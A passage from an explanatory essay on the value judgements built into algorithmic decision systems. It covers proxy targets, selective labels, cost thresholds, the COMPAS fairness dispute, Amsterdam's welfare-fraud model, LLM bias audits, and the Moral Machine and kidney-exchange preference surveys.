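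Whether choosing spending as the target was a technical mistake depends on the hospital's aim. If the hospital wants to help the sickest patients, spending is a poor proxy, and replacing it requires no change in the hospital's values. If the hospital mainly wants to save money, spending may be a good target, and the racial gap is then a consequence of that aim. Nobody can tell from the code which aim the hospital has, so the hospital has to say what the programme is for.

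A simple count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of need, because it gives heart failure the same weight as mild arthritis. The scheme also assumes that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from extra appointments, which may be false for someone whose illness is too advanced for them to help. A hospital that wanted to do the most good would have to estimate how much each patient would benefit, and then decide how to compare, say, a longer life with less pain.

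The doctors' review corrected very little of the gap. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled. Choosing patients at random within each score band, at the actual enrolment rates, would have made that share 18.3 percent, and choosing those with the worst predicted health in each band would have made it 26.9 percent.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

The hospital at least had records of illness for everyone it scored. In many other settings, as with bail, the decision determines whether there is an outcome to record. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working with a company that wanted to use machine learning to decide on small loans. If a loan officer had approved an application that the model would have refused, the repayment record showed which was right. But if the officer had refused one that the model would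 have approved, there was no loan and so no repayment record. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

The resulting uncertainty can be large. Suppose that, out of 1,000 applications, officers refused 100 that a model would have approved. If all 100 applicants would have repaid, the officers made 100 mistakes that the model would have avoided. If all would have defaulted, the model would have made 100 mistakes that the officers avoided. These cases alone could therefore make the model's error rate 10 percentage points lower than the officers' or 10 points higher, a range of 20 points. D’Amour derives the general width of this range from the work of Ben-Michael and colleagues, who studied the Dane County bail score:

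(1 + ℓ) × P

Here P is the share of all cases that the officers refused and the model would have approved, and ℓ is how many times as bad a wrongful refusal is as a default. In the example, P is 0.1, so the width is 0.2 if the two errors are equally bad and 0.3 if a wrongful refusal is twice as bad. The more weight someone gives to wrongful refusals, the less they can learn from the records about whether the model is better.

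Collecting more records from the same officers does not solve this problem, because they would keep refusing the same sorts of people. A randomised trial with two groups of officers, one stricter than the other, can narrow the range because the two groups reveal different outcomes. The New York bail simulation used differences between strict and lenient judges for a similar purpose.

The missing records also tend to favour one side. As D'Amour notes, a default mainly hurts the lender, while a wrongful refusal mainly hurts the applicant. Only the defaults show up in the data, so a lender that judges a model by its recorded losses will give no weight to the people it wrongly refuses, even if nobody at the company considers their interests unimportant. Bail records are lopsided in the same way, because they don't show which defendants were jailed needlessly.

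### Aims that the target leaves out

Complete records would still not tell a designer everything a judge cares about. A bail model might predict whether a defendant will return to court. A judge might also worry about violence against a witness, or think that a jailed defendant would lose their job and leave their children without a carer. If the model recommends release and the judge refuses, the judge may have predicted badly, or may have been pursuing an aim the model leaves out. Kleinberg and colleagues, who ran the New York simulation, call this problem omitted-payoff bias. They tested for it by checking whether their policy did worse on other things judges might care about, such as violent crime and racial disparities. But such a check covers only aims that someone has thought of and can measure.

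This objection has a good reply in the case of bail. American law often requires judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a crime before trial. Where it does, a judge who jails someone to punish them early is breaking the rules, and it is right to leave punishment out of the model. The legislature has then made the main value judgement, but the designer still has to turn it into something the model can predict. For example, a designer who counts every missed hearing equally treats someone whose bus broke down the same as someone who fled the state.

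This narrowness matters more when courts use the same kind of prediction for decisions with broader aims. *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023) observes that courts use factual predictions about reoffending to make normative judgements (judgements about what ought to happen) on sentencing and probation as well as bail. It contrasts systems that predict facts with systems that predict how people would judge those facts. St George's built the second sort, and its program learned the panel's prejudices as well as any good sense it had. A model that predicts reoffending avoids some of this prejudice, but it cannot determine how much reoffending should matter in a sentence. It may also still reflect prejudice, because many datasets record arrests instead of crimes, and arrests depend partly on whom the police watch.

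### Whether software is easier to audit than people

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein accept in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that software can discriminate, but argue that it can also make discrimination easier to detect and correct. Managers who reject a candidate may hide their real reasons or not know them, and nobody can rerun their decision with only the candidate's race changed. An investigator can run that test on a model, and can also find out what target the designers chose, which people they used as training examples and which inputs they allowed. The argument depends on rules that make organisations keep records of these choices and let investigators see them.

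Mullainathan knew first-hand how hard it is to audit people. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), he and Marianne Bertrand sent employers about 5,000 fictitious résumés. Résumés with typically White names received about 50 percent more callbacks than those with typically Black names. This was strong evidence of discrimination in the job market, but it did not show how any particular employer made its decisions or how to change them.

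The St George's case partly supports the argument. IEEE Spectrum reports that discrimination was rampant in British universities at the time, and that St George's was caught because its program gave investigators concrete evidence. The school may not have been the worst offender. About 12 percent of its students had non-European names, compared with 5 percent at Westminster Medical School, though Lowry and Macpherson warn that such figures mean little unless we know who applied.

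Anyone with access could have checked the program, but for years hardly anyone did. It had been screening every applicant for about four years before two senior lecturers reported it to the Commission for Racial Equality in December 1986. An internal review had already noticed that it used names and places of birth, but Franglen assured the reviewers that these rules came from past admissions data and would make only a marginal difference. The commission found that many staff did not know what the program contained, and that those who did had failed to report the bias.

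The health-spending study is better evidence that bias in software can be corrected. Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the tool's manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that, at the same risk scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Together they tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. It would be much harder to change the habits of thousands of doctors by that much. But the researchers could do this work only because they had unusual access to the tool's inputs, target and results, which companies normally keep secret. They also had to decide what to measure, because an audit that compared only predicted and actual spending would have found nothing wrong with the tool.

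Large language models are harder to audit because developers don't build them around a target, such as illness or job performance, that an auditor could inspect. They train the models on enormous amounts of text and then adjust their behaviour for general use. An auditor can still change a detail about a person and see whether the model's answer changes. In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (2025), Omar and colleagues did this with nine models and 1,000 emergency department cases. They presented each case with and without various labels for the patient's race, income, housing, sexuality and gender identity, and collected more than 1.7 million answers, more than anyone could collect from doctors.

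The models recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for patients labelled as having a high income. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often as was clinically indicated. The second result is clearly a fault, since the researchers had a clinical standard to compare it with. The unequal treatment in scans is harder to correct, because the models could order more scans for poor patients or fewer for rich ones. The right choice depends on what each scan would achieve and what else the money could pay for.

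Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks tested models on hiring in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). Earlier tests had suggested that a simple instruction not to discriminate was enough to remove bias. When Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates, the models favoured Black over White candidates and women over men, with differences of up to 12 percent in interview rates. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, which newer ones have since replaced, so the figures may not hold for the systems employers use now. But the result shows that an audit can miss a bias if it tests a model under simpler conditions than those of actual use. The bias also ran opposite to the discrimination found at St George's, so an auditor who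 looked only for that kind would have missed it.

Karvonen and Marks also corrected much of the bias. In models whose weights are public, they identified the patterns of internal activity that corresponded to race and gender, and neutralised those patterns while the models ran. This usually reduced the differences to under 1 percent, and always to under 2.5 percent, with little loss of performance. An employer that rents a commercial model over the internet can run the same tests on it, but generally can't access its internal activity, so the company that built the model would have to make this kind of correction.

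## Value judgements in error costs and fairness rules

Even with a good target and good data, a model only produces a probability, which isn't enough to decide what anyone should do. Suppose a model gives some welfare applications a 30 percent chance of containing a serious error, and 30 of every 100 such applications do contain one. For every 100, an official who investigates them all will trouble 70 people who did nothing wrong, while one who investigates none will miss 30 errors. Which is better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, and the model contains no information about that.

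### Deriving the best threshold

Call the cost of a false positive C_FP and the cost of a false negative C_FN, and assume for simplicity that correct decisions cost nothing. Let p be the probability that the application contains an error. Investigating is then a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Leaving the application alone has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Investigating costs less when p is above the threshold

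t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, t is 0.5, and the official should not investigate the 30 percent application. If a false negative is four times as bad, t is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2, and the official should investigate it. If a false positive is four times as bad, t is 0.8.

Only the ratio of the costs matters, and they need not be financial. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness. Elkan also points out that it can be right to act on the less likely possibility. A bank may reasonably refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because the loss would be large if it were fraudulent.

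The formula also does not specify whose costs to count. A well-known set of German credit records comes with a table in which lending to someone who defaults costs five units and refusing someone who would have repaid costs one. With those costs, a lender should refuse anyone whose chance of default is above one in six. As Elkan reconstructs the reasoning, the five units are the lost loan and the one unit is the lender's lost profit. The table omits the harm to the applicant. If the lender also counted four units of harm to the applicant from a wrongful refusal, the threshold would rise to one in two.

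A programmer who never considers which errors are worse still uses a threshold. The default in scikit-learn, a standard machine-learning library, is 0.5, which scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* describes as "most likely not optimal for the task at hand". Accuracy, the share of decisions a model gets right, counts every mistake equally, so developers who choose the most accurate model also treat the two kinds of error as equally bad. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices*, used a language model to search 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024. Accuracy made up more than half of the measures used at two of them, including FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability. The paper gives the example of a theft of $250 worth of goods, which carries up to a year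 in jail. Choosing the most accurate classifier in that case means treating wrongly jailing someone for a year as no worse than acquitting one shoplifter.

Sometimes no single cost ratio is right for every patient. Treatment for prostate cancer can leave a man impotent or incontinent, while the untreated disease may take 10 to 15 years to threaten his life, and patients reasonably differ in how they value these outcomes. Flores and colleagues therefore recommend comparing models by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened. It corresponds to the average cost of a model's errors over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A developer can use it to pick a model without choosing a cost ratio, but a doctor and patient still need one to decide on treatment.

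### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

Philosophers of science argued about this long before machine learning. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, began with the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that it is probable enough. For Rudner, the probability required depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want far more confidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

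Rudner thought earlier versions of this argument were weak. They relied on the fact that scientists choose which problems to study and have prejudices, but an opponent can reply that the choice comes before the science and that a good scientist tries to keep prejudices out. The decision about how much evidence is enough is harder to dismiss because it is part of the scientific method.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, granted that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, but denied that accepting hypotheses is a scientist's job. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that might contain active virus. The same probability that the batch is safe could be high enough for a vet inoculating a pet monkey and too low for a doctor inoculating a child. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe will therefore serve one of them badly. Applying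 the stricter standard to both would still be wrong for the monkey. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should report the probability and let the doctor and the vet each weigh it against the consequences of a mistake in their own case.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9, and so still makes a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that accepting that hypothesis is no more a scientist's job than accepting any other. But he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his own view and allowed that such difficulties might be fatal to it.

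Whoever is right about science, Jeffrey's reply doesn't apply to a system that acts by itself. A car that detects a possible pedestrian has to brake or not brake, and no person will be given its probability estimate and left to weigh the consequences. Jeffrey's own reasoning supports this. He thought it made no sense to ask how bad it would be to accept a hypothesis mistakenly until we know which action depends on it, and a scientific law may bear on any number of actions. The builders of an automated system know which action depends on its estimate, so they can and must judge how bad a mistake would be.

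An automated system can still keep Jeffrey's division of labour. Engineers could estimate the probabilities while a hospital board or a city council sets the threshold. The largest single trade-off would then be easy to find, and easy to change without retraining the model. The estimates would still involve value judgements, since someone has to choose what to predict and often a proxy for it.

A system that only advises people could just show them the probability. Amsterdam's Smart Check instead labelled each application as worth investigating or not, according to the Algorithm Register, so the city had applied its threshold before an official looked at the case. Even advisers who want to stay neutral may find it hard. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument was flawed but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise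 policy makers, arguing that practical constraints force them to make value judgements.

### The COMPAS dispute

Choosing a threshold means deciding how many errors of each kind to accept overall, but two systems with the same totals can make those errors about different people. The best-known dispute about this began in 2016, when journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool made by Northpointe that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. They compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether those defendants reoffended within two years. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as White defendants. Among those who did, it had rated Black defendants low risk about half as often as White defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

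Northpointe answered that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both groups, since about the same share of Black and White defendants with that rating reoffended. Other researchers defended the tool on the similar ground that defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race, a property called calibration. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, analysed the records of 3,696 Black and 2,454 White defendants and found that both sides' figures were correct.

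Some critics objected that ProPublica's cut-off for "high risk", a score of 4, was too low and should have been 7. Chouldechova found large gaps in the error rates at 7 too. She also thought a cut-off that high was hard to reconcile with published estimates that failing to flag a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone. Under the threshold formula, a ratio of 2.6 means treating anyone with more than a 28 percent chance of reoffending as high risk, and a ratio of 15 lowers this to about 6 percent. By contrast, the jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which would give a threshold of 91 percent if read as a ratio of harms. Blackstone was writing about convictions, where the stakes differ, but the wide range of thresholds shows how much room there is for disagreement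 about how bad each error is.

### Why the fairness measures conflict

Chouldechova's explanation uses four quantities, each measured separately for each group:

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high risk who do reoffend.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who don't reoffend but whom the tool rates high risk.
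- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people who do reoffend but whom the tool rates low risk.

They always satisfy the equation

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

This follows from counting. In a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 0.5, 500 reoffend. A tool with an FNR of 0.35 correctly flags 65 percent of them, or 325 people. If its PPV is 0.6, every three correct flags come with two wrong ones, so it also wrongly flags about 217 people, or 43 percent of the 500 who don't reoffend.

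In another group of 1,000 people with the same PPV and FNR but a base rate of 0.3, the tool correctly flags 195 of the 300 who reoffend and wrongly flags 130 of the 700 who don't, for a false positive rate of 19 percent. A person who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely to get a high-risk rating in the group with the higher base rate, although the rating is equally reliable in both groups. The group with the higher base rate gets more correct flags, so at the same PPV it also gets more wrong ones, and these fall on fewer people who don't reoffend.

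So when base rates differ, an imperfect tool that correctly flags at least one person cannot have the same PPV, false positive rate and false negative rate in both groups. The equation allows any two of the three to match. In the example, the tool could keep its PPV at 0.6 and bring the first group's false positive rate down to 19 percent, but it would then miss 72 percent of that group's reoffenders, compared with 35 percent of the other's. All three can match if the base rates are equal or the tool predicts perfectly. Neither was true in Broward County, where the recorded reoffending rate was 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for White ones. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores. With the same two exceptions, a calibrated score cannot have equal averages across the two groups for both reoffenders and non-reoffenders.

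These trade-offs also arise without software. A judge who sorts defendants by instinct has a PPV and two error rates for each group, and the same equation connects them. Skeem and Lowenkamp, in *Using Algorithms to Address Trade-Offs Inherent in Predicting Recidivism*, likewise argue that predicting reoffending involves these trade-offs whether a person or an algorithm does it. The conflict remains when the decision is handed back to people, but it is hidden because nobody usually calculates a judge's error rates.

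The equation doesn't determine which measure to give up. Someone who wants equal PPVs can argue that a rating should mean the same thing for everyone, because otherwise judges would have to interpret it differently for each race. The case for equal false positive rates can rest on the effect on people who would not have reoffended. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives everyone rated high risk a longer penalty. If the penalty is a year longer, false positive rates of 43 and 19 percent mean that non-reoffenders in the first group serve about three months more on average than those in the second.

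If a high-risk rating brought extra support instead, as some tools intend, a false positive would do much less harm and people would worry more about those the tool missed. Patterns of policing may also distort the recorded base rates. Chouldechova writes that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

### Amsterdam's choice of a fairness rule

Amsterdam had to make this choice for Smart Check. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the first version of the model, before the city reweighted the training data:

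| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of flags that were wrong (1 − PPV) | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share of people not worth investigating whom the model flagged (FPR) | 25.86% | 43.88% |

Three of the measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the share of flags that were wrong suggests bias against Dutch ones. The city chose to equalise the share of each whole group that was wrongly flagged. It rejected the share of flags that were wrong because it thought this measured the efficiency of the predictions and left out the effect on vulnerable groups.

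The city's measure resembles the false positive rate, but it divides the number of people wrongly flagged by everyone in the group, whereas the false positive rate divides it by only those who were not worth investigating. The figures in the table imply that caseworkers had labelled about 47 percent of the Dutch cases and 60 percent of the non-Dutch cases as worth investigating. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 15 percent of each group. This would be perfectly fair under the city's rule, yet among applicants who had done nothing wrong, 28 percent of the Dutch and 37 percent of the non-Dutch would be flagged. The gap would be much smaller among ordinary applicants, few of whom have done anything wrong. If 5 percent of Dutch applicants and 10 percent of non-Dutch applicants had done something wrong, for example, the figures would be 15.8 and 16.7 percent.

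When reweighting narrowed the gap between groups on the city's chosen measure, the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. Lighthouse Reports calls such a trade-off mathematically guaranteed when base rates differ. That is slightly too strong, because groups can have equal false positive rates and equal shares of wrong flags, but only if the city accepts unequal false negative rates.

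Making the model fairer by nationality also made it less fair to parents. It had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and the reweighting widened this gap. The city had not checked for it. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned of this sort of problem. He argued that a model could treat migrants fairly as a whole and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in particular postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

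### The pilot and why the city stopped it

The city's aims also affected the cost of a missed error. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the city was less interested in catching as many fraudsters as possible than in keeping people out of debt, since anyone overpaid has to return the money. A false negative could therefore hurt the applicant as well as public finances. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), from a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and Trouw, reports that the city hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection. However, more than half of the city's investigations of applications found no wrongdoing.

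Taken at face value, Smart Check's threshold of 0.56 implied that a needless investigation was about 1.3 times as bad as a missed error. But the scores overstated the real probabilities, because the "investigation worthy" label was far more common in the training data than among live applications. Elkan gives a formula for correcting a probability when the base rate changes and nothing else does. If the label applied to half of the training examples and 7 percent of live applications, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a real probability of about 9 percent. Investigating at 9 percent makes sense only if a missed error is about ten times as bad as a needless investigation. The inputs are rough, but the result fits Lighthouse Reports' finding that the threshold was too low. The city may therefore have applied a very different value judgement from the one its threshold seemed to imply.

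Internal tests had suggested that the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers, but the live pilot of nearly 1,600 applications did not confirm this. Chance may explain some of the bias that appeared in the pilot, such as the 22 percent gap between women and men in wrong flags. For example, if half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men, the gap would be about 22 percent, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. He and others on the team wanted about another year to test and improve it.

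Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, decided to stop instead. He later told the council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed the algorithm was heavily biased. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

The Pulitzer Center article notes that when Amsterdam stopped the pilot, it went back to its caseworkers, who had shown biases of their own. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this a decision in its own right. He has a point, since the same fairness test would have counted against the caseworkers too. But the model had also failed to reduce investigations, so the pilot's results gave little reason to prefer it.

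Some opponents objected to automating the decision at all, so they would have rejected even a model that passed every test, whatever threshold or fairness measure it used. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory group that includes benefit recipients, persuaded the city to drop age and several other variables, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment. It argued that screening everyone by algorithm was disproportionate because only around 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

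The elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, when the pilot was due to begin, and never voted on it. By then officials had chosen the fairness rule. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, praised the officials' care but thought that questions such as what counts as bias and when profiling is justified should be settled through politics.

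## Learning moral judgements from people's answers

Amsterdam's officials chose the fairness rule for Smart Check themselves. Another way to settle such questions is to ask many people what they would do in particular cases and work out from their answers how much weight they give each consideration. Researchers have tried this mainly with unavoidable crashes and the allocation of donated kidneys. Most people can say which of two patients they would choose, though few could say offhand how many years on a waiting list should count as much as one extra year of life.

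### From choices to weights

Researchers describe pairs of cases, such as two patients who need the same kidney, that differ in a few features. People choose one case from each pair, and a computer finds the weights on the features that best explain each person's choices. The researchers then combine these weights into a single set, which software can use to score cases outside the survey.

The usual formula for finding the weights is the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, apply it to pairs of kidney patients in this form:

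ln [P(A) / P(B)] = β₁(A₁ − B₁) + β₂(A₂ − B₂) + …

P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities that a person chooses patient A and patient B. A₁ and B₁ are the two patients' values on the first feature, and β₁ is the weight the person gives to that feature. The left side is called the log-odds of choosing A. It is zero when the person is equally likely to choose either patient, and positive when they lean towards A.

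Suppose patient A would gain 10 years of life from a transplant and has waited 1 year, while patient B would gain 4 years and has waited 5. Suppose also that the weights are 0.10 per year of life and 0.20 per year waited. A's extra 6 years of life add 0.6 to the log-odds of choosing A, and B's extra 4 years of waiting subtract 0.8. The log-odds are −0.2, so the probability of choosing A is 1 / (1 + e^0.2), or 0.45. Software that follows the more likely choice would give B the kidney. If the weight on a year of life were 0.15 instead, the log-odds would be 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 and the probability 0.52, so A would get it. The decision changes from B to A when that weight rises above about 0.133.

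The computer fits the weights by searching for the values that make the recorded choices most probable. One pair of patients is not enough to determine the weights. In the example, weights of 0.20 and 0.35 also give a probability of 0.45, but a year of waiting then counts as much as 1.75 years of life, not 2. Researchers therefore vary the features independently over many pairs.

A model fitted to survey answers can give weight only to the features that the survey's designers included. If the descriptions never mention whether a patient has young children, the model will give that no weight, even if everyone who answered would have cared about it. The designers therefore make a moral judgement when they choose the features, before anyone answers a question.

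### The Moral Machine

The best-known collection of such answers comes from the Moral Machine, the online survey about unavoidable crashes. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions made by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories between June 2016 and December 2017. Each screen showed a self-driving car that would kill one group of characters if it stayed on course and another if it swerved. Users clicked on the outcome they preferred.

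The researchers studied nine factors. Six concerned the characters: their species (human or pet), number, age, sex, fitness and social status. The other three were whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, whether a group was inside the car or on the road, and whether the car had to swerve to spare it. Each session had 13 dilemmas, with two focused on each character factor and one completely random. The site drew the 12 focused dilemmas from about 26 million possibilities and set the other three factors at random for each one.

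This randomness made each factor's effect fairly simple to estimate. For age, the researchers took the probability that users spared young characters and subtracted the probability that they spared old ones, averaging over everything else in the dilemmas. The result was 0.49, which means that users choosing between a young group and an old one spared the young about three times in four. Unlike Bradley-Terry weights, these averages do not depend on any assumption about how people combine the factors.

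Users most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also tended to spare people crossing legally, people of higher status, fitter people and women, but less strongly. Their weakest preferences were for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course. Among individual characters, users were most likely to spare a baby in a pushchair, and they spared criminals less often than dogs.

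Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters with similar preferences. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one is largely Latin America, plus France and some places with French ties. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, where users also favoured women and fit people more and had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. Some differences were correlated with social conditions. For example, users in countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters more strongly, and users in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of jaywalkers.

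The users were not a representative sample of any country. They had chosen to visit the site, and most were college-educated men in their twenties or thirties. Of those who gave their details, 27 percent were women. When the researchers reweighted the American answers to match the US population by sex, age, income and education, nearly all the effects kept their direction and order. But people who seek out a website about deadly crashes may also be unusual in ways that the reweighting did not correct for.

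Even in a perfect sample, the average view may not be one that anybody holds. If half of a population always spared the young and the other half ignored age, the average effect would be 0.5, almost exactly what the Moral Machine found. Awad and colleagues found that men and women, rich and poor, and religious and non-religious users all leaned the same way on every factor, but this doesn't show how many individuals thought a factor should count for nothing. Users had to choose one of two outcomes, so they could not ask the car to pick at random.

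The dilemmas also left out most of the uncertainty of a real crash. It was always certain who was a child and who would die. Answers may change when people have other options or less certainty. The Moral Machine did not offer an emergency stop, but *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes another survey in which participants wanted the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop by default, whether or not that produced the best result.

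### Turning the answers into a vote

Awad and colleagues wanted to inform policymakers but warned them against treating the results as the final word. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used Moral Machine answers to build a system that could make the choice itself. They intended it as a last resort, for when the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law does not specify what to do.

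"A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making" uses 18.25 million comparisons by 1.3 million people and treats each person as a voter. For each voter it fits 23 weights, which cover the numbers of 20 types of character, the total number of characters, the legality of the crossing, and whether the group was in the car. It uses the Thurstone-Mosteller model, a close relative of Bradley-Terry that turns a difference in scores into a probability with the normal (bell-shaped) curve. A car in an emergency has no time to run 1.3 million models, so the voters' weights are averaged in advance. The system scores each available outcome with the average weights and picks the one with the highest score.

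Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, although this looks more like an average than a vote, many common voting rules would select the same outcome within the averaged model. These include plurality, where the option with the most first places wins, and the Borda count, which gives points for each place in a voter's ranking. The theorem covers any rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never makes an option lose because voters moved it up their rankings. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) obtained a similar result with a different definition of a better option, based on what a majority prefers. It did not resolve how to stop people from answering strategically to influence the outcome.

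But the theorem starts from the averaged model, and averaging can change which outcome wins. Suppose two voters' scores favour outcome A by 1 point each, while a third voter's scores favour B by 2.5. According to the model, the first two would each choose A 84 percent of the time, and the third would choose B 99 percent of the time. A would get 56 percent of the votes on average, but the system would choose B because the average score favours B by about 0.17 points. Voters who answer very consistently tend to get larger weights than those who waver, so they have more influence on the average.

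To test how often averaging changes the result, Noothigattu and colleagues compared the averaged model's choice in 3,000 test cases with the estimated result of a Borda count over the individual voters' models. The two matched 98.2 percent of the time with two options and 95.1 percent with ten, so reversals like the one above are rare in these data. But they treated the individual models as correct, and there is reason to doubt many of them, because each model has 23 weights and each voter had answered only about 14 questions. In a simulation with 10 weights per voter, the method found the right winner 84.3 percent of the time with 30 answers and 92.4 percent with 100.

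Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the error to cancel out over so many voters. That should hold for random errors, but not for errors that most voters share. They also point to two improvements. The first is to assume that voters' weights resemble one another, so that each person's answers help to estimate everyone's weights. Later researchers got better predictions this way. The second is to collect more answers from each person. In a project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that delivers surplus food, many of the few dozen participants compared as many as 100 pairs. Models of their choices predicted further answers with roughly 90 percent accuracy. The participants were staff, volunteers, donors and recipients, so they also knew the problem much better than most visitors to a website know road safety.

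### Breaking ties between kidney patients

Survey answers have a narrower role in kidney exchange. Some patients have a relative or friend who is willing to donate a kidney but is medically incompatible. An exchange swaps donors among such pairs, using software that looks for the largest possible number of transplants. Often several sets of swaps reach the same number. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) uses survey answers only to choose between those sets.

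The researchers also let the public help choose the features. They asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, to name four characteristics that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age came up most often, with 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, though the question had given age as an example. Next came health conditions that people are usually thought to control, such as those linked to drinking, and then general health. Whether a patient had dependants got only 18 mentions in favour, and the researchers dropped that feature.

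The researchers then described eight imaginary patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, had consumed either one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before they were diagnosed, and were either otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. A new group of 289 people compared all 28 possible pairs. The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank was chosen 94 percent of the time, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer was chosen 6.4 percent of the time.

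Freedman and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry score to each patient. In this version of the model, the probability of choosing one patient over another is the first patient's score divided by the sum of both scores. The top patient scored 1, and an otherwise identical patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.236, which implies that people would choose the healthier one 81 percent of the time. The scores measure how reliably people prefer one patient to another, so these do not mean that people think saving the healthier patient is four times as important. If everyone thought one patient very slightly more deserving than another, they would all choose that patient, and the ratio of the two scores would be enormous.

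Nobody in the survey had compared, say, two patients of one kind with three of another, so the researchers never let the scores reduce the number of transplants. In simulations of five years of matching, the standard software and the new version each matched about 61.7 percent of patients. The standard version matched all eight kinds of patient about equally often, but the new one matched the highest-scoring kind nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring kind. Almost all of the change affected patient-donor pairs whose combination of blood types made them hard to match. Easier pairs usually found a match whatever their score.

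When the researchers also replaced the scores with nearly equal numbers in the same order, running from 1 down to 0.993, the matches hardly changed. When scores only break ties, their order matters much more than their size, so this use avoids much of the difficulty of interpreting the numbers. But the system still determines who waits longer, and Freedman and colleagues did not recommend using their results in a real exchange unless doctors, patients and policymakers helped set the weights.

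### When people change their answers

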